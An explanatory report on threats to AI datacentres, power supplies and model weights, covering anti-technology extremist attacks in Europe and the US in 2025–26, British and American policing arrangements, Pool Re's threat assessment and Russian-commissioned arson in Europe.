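# Attacks on AI datacentres and AI systems, and how police and governments protect them

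## What AI infrastructure is and who protects it

AI infrastructure consists of the datacentres, chips, power and network links, and stored models that artificial intelligence services depend on. A datacentre is a building full of computers that store data or run software for users elsewhere. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the answer comes from a machine in one of these buildings, which may well be in another country.

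Datacentres existed for decades before the current AI boom, and for most of that time few people thought of them as targets. Greg Parker, who oversees datacentre construction work at the consultancy FTI, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that hardly anybody used to worry about "big boxes" in remote places. By 2026, extremists, saboteurs working for foreign states, and armies had all attacked datacentres, the power lines that feed them or people linked to them. In March of that year, drones hit Amazon's sites in the Middle East.

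### What a datacentre needs to run

The computers stand in racks, in halls with strictly controlled entry. AI work runs mostly on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Only a few companies make these chips, so an owner who loses a hall full of them may wait a long time for replacements.

A large AI site can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city. The power usually arrives through a substation, which lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. If the grid fails, batteries power the site for some minutes while diesel generators start. Nearly all the electricity the site uses becomes heat, so the cooling plant has to run whenever the chips do. Fibre-optic cables connect the site to its users and to other datacentres. Once open, the site needs few people: technicians, guards and visiting contractors.

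The systems that control a datacentre's cooling, fire suppression and doors matter as much as its chips. Engineers call these systems operational technology. Anthony Ferrante, FTI's head of cybersecurity and a former White House official, told Bloomberg Government that people tend to overlook them, and that someone who took them over could in effect shut down every computer in the building.

A datacentre also depends on infrastructure outside its fence, where its guards have no authority. Dave Wulf, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, pointed out that an attack on a substation or water system could take a datacentre down, and that banks, pipelines and hospitals rely on datacentres. Some datacentre owners now build their own substations.

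### Training, serving and shared sites

Companies use AI datacentres to train models and to serve them. Training, the process that creates a model, uses thousands of chips working on a single calculation for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together, and a fault in one part can hold up the rest. Because no customer is waiting for an answer, a training site can be far from any city if power is cheap there. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users. Each request is separate and takes seconds. A company can keep copies of the same model at many sites and direct users away from any site that fails.

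An attack therefore does different damage at each. During training, engineers save the half-trained model at intervals and restart from the last saved copy, so in a brief power cut they lose the work done since that copy and the time it takes to restart. Bloomberg Government's claim that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training is probably too strong for a short outage. Losing the whole building is far worse, because few other sites have enough chips in one place to take over the job.

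Serving should be more robust if the other sites have room for the extra traffic and switching to them works. Companies have had few real chances to practise the switch.

Many datacentres that run AI also do other work. The largest technology companies, or hyperscalers, often fill a whole datacentre themselves, while smaller customers rent space in a shared one. Either way, the same building may hold a bank's payment records, a hospital's appointment system and a government department's email. These organisations rent computing from the companies that sell AI, and running an AI model close to the data it works on is convenient. Nobody can tell from outside the building which racks run AI, so an attack aimed at AI may well disable a clinic's systems too.

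Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor at the US Justice Department, told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to know how many things would stop working, at least briefly, if an AI datacentre went down. The US government's cyber agency had set out to investigate this, including how a datacentre failure might spread to healthcare, but a partial government shutdown halted the work in early 2026.

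### Model weights

AI infrastructure includes model weights as well as buildings and machines. A modern AI model is a very long calculation, and its weights are the billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers in it. Training starts with the weights set more or less at random. Computers run the calculation on an example, measure how far the output is from the right one, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights have values that make the model useful, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

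A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training it may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Burning down a datacentre will rarely destroy a finished model, since the company almost certainly keeps copies elsewhere. Stealing the weights damages no buildings and interrupts no services, so the owner may not notice for months. A thief with enough chips can then run the model where the owner can't watch for misuse or close an account, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Theft is not a concern for models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese and American companies do.

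### Kinds of attack and kinds of attacker

Attacks on AI infrastructure fall into three types. A physical attack, such as arson, gunfire, cable cutting or a bombing, damages equipment or hurts people. A cyber attack uses access to computers to disrupt them, lock their owners out or spy. Theft in AI mostly means stealing model weights or chips. These types overlap. A hacker who switches off the cooling can shut down a datacentre just as a fire can, and a thief may get the weights by hacking, bribing a technician or carrying out a drive. The distinction is still useful because each type is detected differently and different people respond to it.

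The attackers fall into four groups, according to what they want and who stands behind them.

**Extremists and lone attackers** act from conviction or grievance, usually without a sponsor. Some are anti-technology extremists, who support violence to stop or destroy modern technology. This view appears in several ideologies and among people with no other ideology. Extremists and lone attackers target people as well as buildings. In Indianapolis, someone fired on the home of an official who had backed a local datacentre, though the shooting alone does not establish what the gunman believed.

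**Hired saboteurs** damage property because a foreign state pays or directs them to, often after recruiting them online. The state wants disruption it can deny causing, while the saboteur may only want the money. Security officials call this kind of hostile action, short of open war, a state threat. In June 2026 the British government introduced powers against organisations, including proxy groups, that carry out such activity for foreign states (Home Office, *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations*, 2026).

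**Armed forces** attack datacentres as part of a war, openly or nearly so, with weapons that no private guard can stop.

**Hackers and insiders** work through computer access. Hackers break in from outside, some for criminal profit and some for a government. Insiders are employees or contractors who misuse access the company gave them. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of datacentre professionals, more than half of respondents cited human threats, "internal or external", as the biggest risk to their infrastructure. That category includes disgruntled technicians, foreign hackers and arsonists, so operators can't use the result to decide which of these threats to spend money on.

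One person can belong to two groups. For example, a technician who copies model weights for a foreign intelligence service is both an insider and a state-sponsored attacker. In both Britain and the United States, the kind of attacker affects which agency takes the lead, but police may take weeks to identify it.

### Who does what in Britain

England and Wales have 43 local police forces, and the one that covers a datacentre is the first to respond to an emergency there. It closes the road, protects the scene and investigates ordinary crime such as trespass or arson. Most of its officers don't carry guns, so an armed attack requires specialist firearms teams.

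If the attack looks like terrorism or the work of a foreign state, Counter Terrorism Policing takes over the investigation. Its remit covers hostile acts by parts of states such as Russia, China and Iran. It describes itself as a collaboration of the 43 forces with the police services of Scotland and Northern Ireland. Its officers investigate suspects alongside MI5, the domestic intelligence service, which has no power of arrest. They also advise likely targets on security and give some of them armed protection.

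Datacentres are one of many demands on Counter Terrorism Policing and MI5, which have more than 800 live investigations involving thousands of people and say they have to choose every day which to put first. Roughly three quarters of this work concerns Islamist terrorism and a quarter the extreme right, with a small number of left-wing and single-issue cases. Anti-technology extremists could fall into more than one of these categories, so the figures don't show how many there are. The national threat level, a judgement about terrorism in general rather than datacentres, has been "severe" since April 2026, meaning that an attack is highly likely.

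Two other bodies give advice but do not police or guard sites. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises organisations on making themselves harder to attack, through measures such as fences, doors and staff vetting. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives equivalent advice on computer systems and helps victims of serious hacks.

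### The planned National Police Service

In January 2026 the British government proposed a National Police Service, which would eventually absorb Counter Terrorism Policing, the National Crime Agency (which pursues serious and organised crime) and the regional organised crime units. This would help with attacks on datacentres by putting terrorism, sabotage for a foreign state and serious cybercrime under one organisation. It would also give Counter Terrorism Policing a firmer legal basis, since it is now a collaboration that forces can opt out of. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that the service would cover the whole UK, with full operational powers in England and Wales and a different remit in Scotland and Northern Ireland (Parallel Parliament, *Police Reform White Paper Debate*, 2026).

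The National Police Service does not exist yet. In September, Mahmood said in the Home Affairs Committee's *The work of the Home Office* (2026) that the service needs a statute to settle, among other things, the balance of power between its commissioner and the home secretary. Drafting of the bill was "well under way", but she would not give a firm timetable until it reached Parliament. On 18 November, the Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) set out a three-layer structure. About 200 local commands would handle everyday crime, specialist services above them would supply firearms teams and forensics, and the National Police Service would sit at the top. The announcement gave no launch date.

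Most of the opposition is to another part of the reform, merging the 43 forces into a few large ones. Shaw (2026), in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*, counted 29 elected police and crime commissioners and two deputy mayors against the mergers, and saw no prospect yet of the legislation they require. In Counter Terrorism Policing's joint statement, *National Police Service*, the counter-terrorism network, the Metropolitan Police and the chief constables' council all backed the national service, but warned that it must not cut national investigators off from neighbourhood officers.

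Even if the bill passes, the transfer of counter-terrorism policing, the change that matters most here, will come last. Ministers expected to make it early in the next Parliament, and according to Shaw most pundits expect the election in 2028. Police will therefore respond to attacks on British datacentres under the present arrangement for some years.

### Who does what in the United States

American policing is far more fragmented, with thousands of city police departments and county sheriffs. Their officers respond first and are usually armed. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads on terrorism, on espionage and sabotage for foreign states, and on serious hacking, responsibilities that Britain divides between several bodies. The FBI works with local officers through joint terrorism task forces.

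The Department of Homeland Security has a supporting role. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises companies on physical and digital protection, and much of what it offers is voluntary. The department also supports fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. A fusion centre might connect a threat posted online in one state with a suspicious van outside a datacentre in another, then pass the lead to officers who can act on it.

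This arrangement was under strain in the spring of 2026. In the third month of the shutdown, Scott Algeier, who runs an organisation through which technology companies share threat intelligence, told Bloomberg Government that CISA had been largely silent since the shutdown began. The FBI seems to have filled some of the gap. It increased its contacts with datacentre owners, and members of Algeier's organisation were in regular touch with its office in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of datacentres.

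### What is left to the operator

The operator is responsible for all security at the site until the police arrive. Operators use fences, cameras, guards, biometric checkpoints and, at a few sites, robot dogs. Many hire contractors to provide these services. Salute, a contractor that works for about 80% of datacentre operators worldwide, reported a sharp rise in enquiries about security in the weeks before the end of April 2026.

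Private guards can watch a site, challenge and delay intruders, and call for help. They generally have no more power of arrest than any other citizen, and in Britain they carry no firearms. They cannot defend a site against an air force, and Levine doubted that datacentres could do much to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet.

In the United States, a site's protection has so far depended mostly on what its owner or main customer asks for. State and federal rules require companies to report some data breaches, but only after they happen, and as of April 2026 the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting security requirements specific to datacentres. Within a single building, the contractor secures the doors and the technology company encrypts the data. In a shared site, each tenant also has its own arrangements with the landlord, and Ferrante thought that sharing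 makes it harder to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

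## Extremists and lone attackers

The oldest reported plot against a British datacentre dates from 2007, when, according to press reports, a cell affiliated with al-Qaeda planned to attack Telehouse Europe, a London site where many internet networks connect. The plot was unrelated to AI, and no attack followed. Pool Re's *Media and communications Sector terrorism threat assessment* (2026) quotes an account in which the suspects planned to get into the building, "possibly to blow it up from the inside". Pool Re, which reinsures British insurers against terrorism losses, adds that the exact nature of the plot remains unclear.

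Nearly two decades later, attackers began to give AI as a reason. Between November 2025 and April 2026, people set fire to an AI building site near Paris, blacked out part of Berlin, shot at a councillor's home in Indianapolis and threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Much of the evidence about motive comes from statements claiming responsibility. These aren't proof, because anyone can write one, including a foreign agent who wants anarchists to take the blame.

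### The fire at Meudon

In November 2025 arsonists attacked a construction site at Equinix's datacentre in Meudon, just outside Paris, where the company was building an AI campus to supply the dense power and cooling that AI training needs. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, attributes the fire to an insurrectionary anarchist cell, a small group that believes in attacking the state and its allies now rather than building a mass movement first.

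In their statement, the attackers accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. They claimed that the company works with arms manufacturers whose AI systems help to select targets in Gaza and to police borders. Their complaint was about the war and immigration policy as well as AI, and they might have attacked an ordinary arms factory for the same reasons.

Lubrano gives no figure for the damage and mentions no arrests. The campus was unfinished, so the fire probably delayed its opening without interrupting anything AI users depended on.

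### Attacks on the power supply

The Berlin attack in January 2026 did far more harm. Attackers burned cables at a cable bridge in Lichterfelde, in the south-west of the city, and cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. Koch-Klaucke (2026), in *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*, put the number of people affected at 100,000. Many of them had no electricity or heating for days.

An anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") claimed responsibility for the attack. It said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and the datacentres that use so much power for AI. Lubrano's account of the damage mentions no datacentre, and any in the area should have had backup batteries and generators. Households had neither, so the attack mainly affected people at home.

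By mid-July, Germany's federal criminal police had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough. A few days later, Mandurino (2026), in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, reported that investigators had apparently identified suspects. This did not establish in court that the Vulkangruppe's claim was true.

The network has existed since 2011 and, by Lubrano's count, has since carried out at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure, including railways and power lines. In 2024 it sabotaged the power supply of Tesla's car factory in Grünheide, near Berlin. Production stopped for several days, and Tesla put its losses at "several hundred million euros". In 2025 anarchists burned pylons supplying the Adlershof technology park in Berlin. Tens of thousands of households lost power, some for days, and the attack caused tens of millions of euros in damage.

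France has had similar attacks. In Grenoble in 2022, anarchists who wanted to hit two companies in the chip industry cut power to thousands of people and hundreds of other businesses. During the 2025 Cannes Film Festival, arson at a substation and pylons affected about 160,000 homes, and those who claimed it said they were also targeting nearby technology factories. In April 2026, attackers placed incendiary devices at electrical facilities around Bourges that supply arms factories. At about the same time, incendiary devices were used at the building site of a new technology centre in Pisa, Italy. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the ties between technology, research and war.

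Attackers choose the power supply partly because industry depends on it and partly because its cables and pylons cross public land, where they are hard to guard. But an attacker who cuts a cable cuts off everyone on the same part of the grid, and a large datacentre is among the customers best prepared to keep running.

People other than anarchists also attack power grids. In August 2025 an American court sentenced a neo-Nazi to 20 years for plotting to have people shoot at substations in Maryland. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation in San Jose, California, that supplied Silicon Valley, causing more than $15 million of damage, and escaped. Nobody knows who they were or what they wanted, although Pool Re lists the shooting among terrorist incidents.

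### Two attacks on homes in April 2026

Gunfire woke Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis city-county council, at about 12.45 a.m. on 6 April 2026. Someone had fired 13 rounds into his home. Gibson said a note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, he had backed a proposed datacentre in his district, where residents had been protesting about its effects on the neighbourhood and the environment.

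Bullet holes confirm the shooting, but the motive is inferred. The note and the timing strongly suggest a link to the datacentre. In June, *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) still described the shooting only as "reportedly linked" to the datacentre and named no suspect. If the note means what it seems to, the gunman may have been furious about this one building and had no wider ideology.

The attack on Altman came four days later. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. Prosecutors allege that he threw a Molotov cocktail at the executive's home, then went to the company's headquarters, where he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The attack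 damaged property but did not hurt Altman.

Police arrested Moreno-Gama at the headquarters. They say he had incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document headed "Your Last Warning". The document called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors say that he also admitted in it to trying to kill the chief executive, and that he emailed a version to his former college the same day. They have published images that they say show him throwing the bottle and hitting the doors. Federal prosecutors charged him with explosives and firearms offences, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

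If the documents are Moreno-Gama's, the evidence of his motive is unusually direct. He had apparently argued online that humanity would probably not survive the competition between AI developers. Months before the attack, he reportedly spoke of "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. His alleged fear for humanity's survival does not resemble the politics of the Vulkangruppe, the Berlin anarchists who objected to the resources AI datacentres consume.

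Two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police arrested two people over a shot allegedly fired towards the same property. Police held the pair on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun, an accusation of recklessness rather than an attempt on Altman's life.

### Incidents since June 2026

Several incidents in the second half of the year fall between protest and attack. In July, activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, at a future Microsoft datacentre (Wilkins, 2026, *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid*). By early November, Dutch police had arrested hundreds of people at a protest against another Microsoft site and seized break-in tools and items they suspected were stolen from the building site (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns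 violent*). Police at large protests often detain people for trespass or for refusing to leave, so the number of arrests doesn't show how many people were violent.

In Montreal in mid-September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at a building belonging to Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. One slogan read "burn the data centers". Vandals also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. In *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, Wilkins (2026) treats the damage as popular anger at politicians who won't listen. That may be right, but ten people are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The headline also goes further than the police, who described broken windows and painted walls but didn't mention anyone ransacking the inside.

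Germany had the most serious cases. At the start of September, shortly before state elections, investigators were dealing with attacks on two power stations, in North Rhine-Westphalia and Brandenburg. Eikmanns (2026) wrote in *Vulkangruppe oder staatliche Auftraggeber* on 2 September that the attacks seemed to follow the same pattern, which suggested that a foreign state was responsible rather than the Vulkangruppe. Police had not yet arrested anyone. A day later, a letter from a supposed lone attacker claimed responsibility for the attack on the substation at Brandenburg's Jänschwalde power station. Police were checking whether it was genuine, according to RTL's *Bekennerschreiben nach Angriff auf Umspannwerk aufgetaucht* (2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Europaweite Ermittlungen* reported that by that evening officers were examining another substation and the inquiry extended across Europe.

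Within two days, the public had heard the same events variously blamed on an anarchist network, a foreign government and a lone attacker. Each explanation would call for a different investigation. Even if the letter was genuine, the attack on a coal-fired power station may have had nothing to do with AI.

On the night of 4 to 5 October 2026, someone burned high-voltage cables under a footbridge in a business park in Marzahn, in eastern Berlin. Nineteen businesses lost power for 106 minutes, until the grid company connected a mobile generator. The Berlin government had no reports of injuries. It gave these details in November, in reply to a question from two opposition legislators (Kohler and Vallendar, 2026, *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026*). The question also describes a statement that a group calling itself "Kinder des Zorns"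 ("children of wrath") posted online on the day of the attack. The group said it was targeting three technology companies because they make "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. It also wanted to damage Berlin's reputation as a place for technology and arms firms.

The statement referred to the January attack in Lichterfelde. The same people may have carried out both attacks, or newcomers may have copied a widely reported method. Berlin's police and domestic intelligence service had no information about the group and knew of no link to the Vulkangruppe. By 6 November investigators were treating the motive as left-wing. They would not say whether they believed the statement was authentic.

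### Several ideologies, two kinds of target

The attacks include a burnt cable in Berlin and a petrol bomb in San Francisco. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, argues that the attackers have come to choose similar targets without belonging to one campaign. There is some coordination, for instance through calls to action on anarchist blogs, but most of the attackers are individuals or small cells acting separately.

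In this account, anti-technology extremists see technology as a single system, a "mega-machine" in which every part supports the others and people are merely cogs. They believe it threatens people's livelihoods, their sense of what it is to be human, and finally their survival. They ultimately want to get rid of it. AI has become a favourite target because it raises all three fears and is now the best-known symbol of technological change.

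People come to this view for different reasons. Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a way for the state and a wealthy elite to control everyone else. Eco-extremists want to defend wild nature against civilisation. One such network, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and has claimed 48 attacks in all, though it has become less active. Eco-fascists combine the defence of nature with far-right politics. Some attackers, apparently including those in San Francisco and Indianapolis, have no ties to these movements.

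They attack two kinds of target, a pattern Lubrano calls "two-track violence". The first is people who represent technology, such as executives and researchers. The model for these attacks is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 in the United States between 1978 and 1996. Attacks on people are meant as an example for others to follow, an idea that anarchists call propaganda of the deed. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote something similar, that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". The second kind of target is infrastructure, including datacentres, power grids and research centres. The reasoning is that if modern society depends on a few vital systems, destroying enough of them might bring it down. Extremists who want to speed up a collapse in this way are known as accelerationists, and many are on the far right.

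The distinction is useful for planning security because people and infrastructure need different protection. Guards and fences at a datacentre don't protect a councillor at home, and assigning bodyguards to people leaves pylons exposed. Lubrano therefore recommends better protection for staff and more spare capacity in infrastructure, so that losing a single cable causes less disruption.

The account is weaker as an explanation of motive. The attackers at Bourges objected to arms factories and those at Marzahn to military products, and it isn't clear that either group wanted to abolish technology. Somebody who shoots at a house over a local datacentre may not object to datacentres elsewhere. Moreno-Gama allegedly feared one technology. Calling them all anti-technology extremists shows how their targets overlap, but may make their aims look more alike than they are.

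Lubrano also stresses that most opposition to datacentres is peaceful and concerns their harm to society and the environment. Many people worry about lost jobs or even human extinction without wanting to hurt anyone. Police who treat them as potential terrorists lose people who might have reported a threat, and appear to confirm what extremists say about the state. This advice is sound whether or not the theory behind it is right.

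### The accountability gap

Lubrano describes who attacks and what they attack, but says less about why AI in particular would make people violent. One explanation, which Lubrano cites, is that AI creates an "accountability gap".

Suppose a welfare office's AI system rejects somebody's claim for disability benefit. The engineers designed the system months earlier and had never heard of the claimant. A manager bought it, and a clerk passed on the result. Each played a small part, but none of them decided to refuse this person. The claimant has been harmed and can't find anyone who is responsible.

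Companies can put AI into use in months, but courts and regulators take years to adapt to a new technology. People who believe AI has harmed them may therefore conclude, sometimes correctly, that they have no legitimate way to get redress. Researchers on political violence have long found that angry people are more likely to act when they can identify a person responsible for their trouble. If they can't find out who made the decision, they may direct their anger at someone or something visible, such as a well-known chief executive, a councillor who supported a datacentre, or the datacentre itself. If the chief executive hires bodyguards, an attacker may choose someone easier to reach.

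The same reasoning applies to workers who lose their jobs to software and to families in a war zone where AI helps the army pick targets. According to the theory, they blame a visible person or building instead of the system, which they cannot see.

This theory is built from historical comparisons. It gives no rate at which grievances turn into attacks, and nobody has yet tested it against a representative set of cases. Hundreds of millions of people have some reason to resent AI, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over it. Defenders of the theory can reply that grievance is only a necessary condition, and that people must also go through the usual processes of radicalisation. But that makes the theory hard to refute, because it then fits any number of attacks.

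The known cases only partly fit the theory. The choice of a local politician and a chief executive as targets fits well, but the theory dates from April 2026 and drew on those two attacks, so they can't be used to test it. The reasons attackers give fit less well. The attackers at Meudon named a company and said exactly what they thought it had done. Gibson had supported the datacentre, so anyone angry about it could easily find someone responsible. Moreno-Gama allegedly feared a disaster that had not yet happened, and he too thought he knew who would be to blame.

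The anarchists may simply have added AI datacentres to an existing list of targets. The Vulkangruppe was attacking infrastructure in 2011, and its hostility to capitalism, the state and fossil fuels doesn't depend on anything AI has done. The attacks on mobile phone masts in 2020 also show that people may attack a technology that has harmed nobody. The masts were easy targets, and people who falsely believed that 5G signals spread Covid-19 destroyed about 90 of them in Britain.

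The theory may still be useful for other kinds of cases. The clearest support for it would be an attack by someone who had been directly harmed by an AI system and had tried to complain without success. None of the attacks described here is known to fit that description.

### Pool Re's assessment for Britain

In March 2026 Pool Re published its assessment of the terrorist threat to British datacentres. It applies the Probability Yardstick, a scale that British intelligence analysts use to give phrases such as "likely" a fixed range of probabilities. The table gives the assessment's main judgements about terrorism and protest, with the ranges printed there.

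| Judgement for Britain | Phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists could have the intent to attack datacentres | Realistic possibility | 40–54% |
| Terrorists could have the capability for a sophisticated attack, such as one with explosives or firearms | Realistic possibility | 40–54% |
| Any attack at this time would come from an individual or small cell using simple means, such as fire or a vehicle | Highly likely | 76–90% |
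| Any attack would mainly aim to damage or disrupt the site, not to hurt people there | Almost certain | Over 90% |
| An attacker would be from the extreme right, or hold a left-wing, anarchist or single-issue ideology | Likely | 55–75% |
| Accelerationists would pose an emerging threat | Likely | 55–75% |
| Islamist terrorists would currently have the intent to target datacentres | Unlikely | 25–39% |
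| Non-violent activists could have the intent to protest at datacentres | Realistic possibility | 40–54% |

The first row gives a roughly even chance that terrorists could have the *intent* to attack, which is a much weaker claim than a roughly even chance of an attack. Pool Re gives no probability that an attack will happen, and it sets no time limit on these judgements. Several of the other rows describe what an attack would probably look like, and nobody can check them until one occurs.

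Pool Re's analysts stopped collecting intelligence on 26 January 2026, before the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco, but their evidence looks thin even for what was known by then. Their only British example is the alleged Telehouse plot, which they say demonstrated terrorists' "intent and capability". A plot whose nature is still unclear can't show much capability. Their foreign examples are all American, including a man's foiled plan to bomb an Amazon datacentre. They omit the Meudon fire and the Berlin blackout, which happened before the cut-off and in countries closer to Britain. They also omit the attacks on about 90 phone masts, the closest Britain had come to a wave of attacks on communications infrastructure.

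The judgement about simple methods has mostly proved right. Later attackers acted alone or in small groups, and used petrol bombs, incendiary devices, hammers or other objects that could break a window. The exception is the gunfire in Indianapolis, because Pool Re counts firearms as sophisticated. That is reasonable in Britain, where guns are much harder to get, but in the United States a shooting may take no more preparation than a fire.

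The assessment's judgement that attackers would target equipment rather than people applies to attacks on datacentres, and no later case contradicts it. But the two American attacks in April were on homes, which the assessment does not cover. A British company that relied on it alone might protect its server halls well but overlook the risk to its executives and to the councillors who vote on its planning applications.

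The German and French cases fit the prediction that attackers would be left-wing or anarchist. Moreno-Gama would fit too, if the allegations are true, but only because the predicted "single-issue" category can cover almost any strong opinion. Nothing since January suggests that Islamist terrorists have become interested in datacentres. The alleged Telehouse plotters were linked to al-Qaeda, but Pool Re reasons that Islamist terrorists now prefer to kill large numbers of people, and a datacentre has few people in it.

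None of the later incidents described here took place in Britain, so they can't show whether the British estimates were right, but they give some reason to think the first is now too low. Since the cut-off, attackers elsewhere have targeted people connected with AI as well as the power supply, and a slogan calling for datacentres to burn has appeared on a research institute's wall. Extremists in Britain can read about these incidents. An analyst repeating the exercise in December 2026 would probably raise the rating for terrorists' intent from "realistic possibility" to "likely", but would still have no basis for predicting when or where an attack might happen.

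### Why nobody has a reliable count

Nobody knows how many such attacks there have been or how quickly the number is rising. No comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists, as Lubrano points out, and researchers often file these cases under other headings, such as anarchist, environmentalist or right-wing. Even the Unabomber, who wanted to destroy industrial society, is often classified as an environmentalist.

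Police figures are incomplete too. When Kohler and Vallendar asked how many arson and sabotage attacks Berlin had suffered on its energy, rail and telecoms systems since 2020, the city's government replied that police have no definition of a "sabotage attack" and so can't search for one. Police couldn't retrieve the relevant ordinary crimes from their system either, so the government could count only cases with a suspected political motive. The figures therefore leave out a cable fire if investigators can't guess the motive. Police enter a political case as soon as they learn of it and may change its category later, so the totals for past years keep changing. One case can also include several crimes and suspects.

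Counts of infrastructure attacks depend heavily on which incidents are included. Humpal's dataset of infrastructure terrorism in the United States covers 194 incidents between 1970 and mid-2025, yet the same research reports 163 direct attacks on the power grid in 2022 alone. The two counts must be based on different definitions. The grid count presumably includes much gunfire and vandalism with no known political purpose, so comparing the two would suggest a surge in terrorism that may not have happened.

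Deciding what to count is even harder for attacks on AI infrastructure. Anyone keeping a tally has to decide whether to include acid balloons and threats. Including the Berlin blackout because the Vulkangruppe mentioned datacentres would make the total depend on a claim that may be false, but excluding it would leave out the most disruptive attack carried out in the name of stopping AI. Publicity also distorts the numbers. After the firebombing of Altman's home, journalists had good reason to report broken windows at an AI institute, which they might have ignored a year earlier.

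Broader terrorism figures are of limited help in measuring anti-technology violence. Europol, the European Union's police agency, attributed 46% of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in Europe to left-wing and anarchist terrorists in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. These shares cover attacks for every left-wing and anarchist cause, and they can rise simply because other terrorists attacked less. Lubrano writes of "mounting escalation" in anti-technology violence, and the attacks of 2026 make that plausible. But without a consistent count from earlier years, nobody can say how much of the apparent rise is due to greater attention rather than more violence.

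## Saboteurs hired by foreign states

German investigators struggled to identify who had attacked the power grid in September 2026, partly because burnt cables can look the same whether a hired saboteur or an extremist set the fire. The German interior minister has said that foreign powers could also use extremist groups as proxies, according to *Germany probes suspected arson near defense firm as sabotage concerns mount*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A sincere anarchist might therefore be acting on behalf of a foreign government.

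### How a state commissions a fire

After Russia invaded the whole of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats, many of whom they accused of spying. That left Russia with fewer intelligence officers in Europe, and hiring people over the internet was a cheap substitute. The Associated Press has since counted more than 210 incidents in Europe that Western officials regard as Russian-linked sabotage or other "malign activity". Few of these cases have been tried in court.

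Recruitment usually starts online. Tomasz Siemoniak, the Polish minister overseeing the intelligence services, said that Russia began recruiting disposable agents in Poland on platforms such as Telegram in early 2024 (*Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia*, Associated Press report carried by ABC News, 2026). Denmark's security service has found Russia approaching Danes on social media and gaming platforms. The tasks can be as small as photographing a company's premises, and a recruit may not realise that someone else will use the pictures to plan an attack.

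An intelligence officer usually reaches a recruit through at least one intermediary, such as a criminal gang or an anonymous account. The officer picks a target, and the intermediary finds someone to attack it, agrees a price and passes on instructions. The recruit may then bring in friends. Each person needs to know only the next person in the chain, and some of those arrested say they did not know they were working for Russia.

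Every step leaves evidence. Recruitment leaves messages, which may survive on the recruit's phone after the recruiter has deleted the account. The journey to the target leaves camera footage, phone location records and perhaps a car-hire record or a taxi driver who remembers the passengers. Payment leaves a bank transfer or an entry in a cryptocurrency's public ledger. The ledger shows only an account number, though, and the company that knows the owner's name may be in a country that won't help police. Many paymasters want a video of the fire before they pay. The video is excellent evidence against the person who filmed it, and it also suggests that they filmed it for someone else.

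Almost all of this evidence concerns the people most directly involved in the attacks. An officer in Moscow who gives an order to an intermediary in Moscow leaves no evidence that European police can seize. Police may therefore identify an arsonist within days but never find out who chose the target.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

British police made more progress than most forces in investigating a 2024 arson attack. On the night of 20 March, arsonists burned a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. The fire did about £1 million of damage.

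The organiser, Dylan Earl, was a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire who did not go to the warehouse. He had been exchanging Telegram messages with an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that Britain had banned as a terrorist group six months earlier. Earl and an accomplice, Jake Reeves, found other men to start the fire, and one of them filmed it. Afterwards the person running the account complained that Earl had gone ahead without approval, and cast doubt on the payment. Police arrested Earl about three weeks after the fire. By then he was discussing a plan to burn a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a Russian critic of the Kremlin.

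Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and to offences under the National Security Act 2023, a law written partly for cases like this. In July 2025 a jury convicted three more men of aggravated arson and acquitted a fourth, accused of driving them. That October a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and Reeves to 12.

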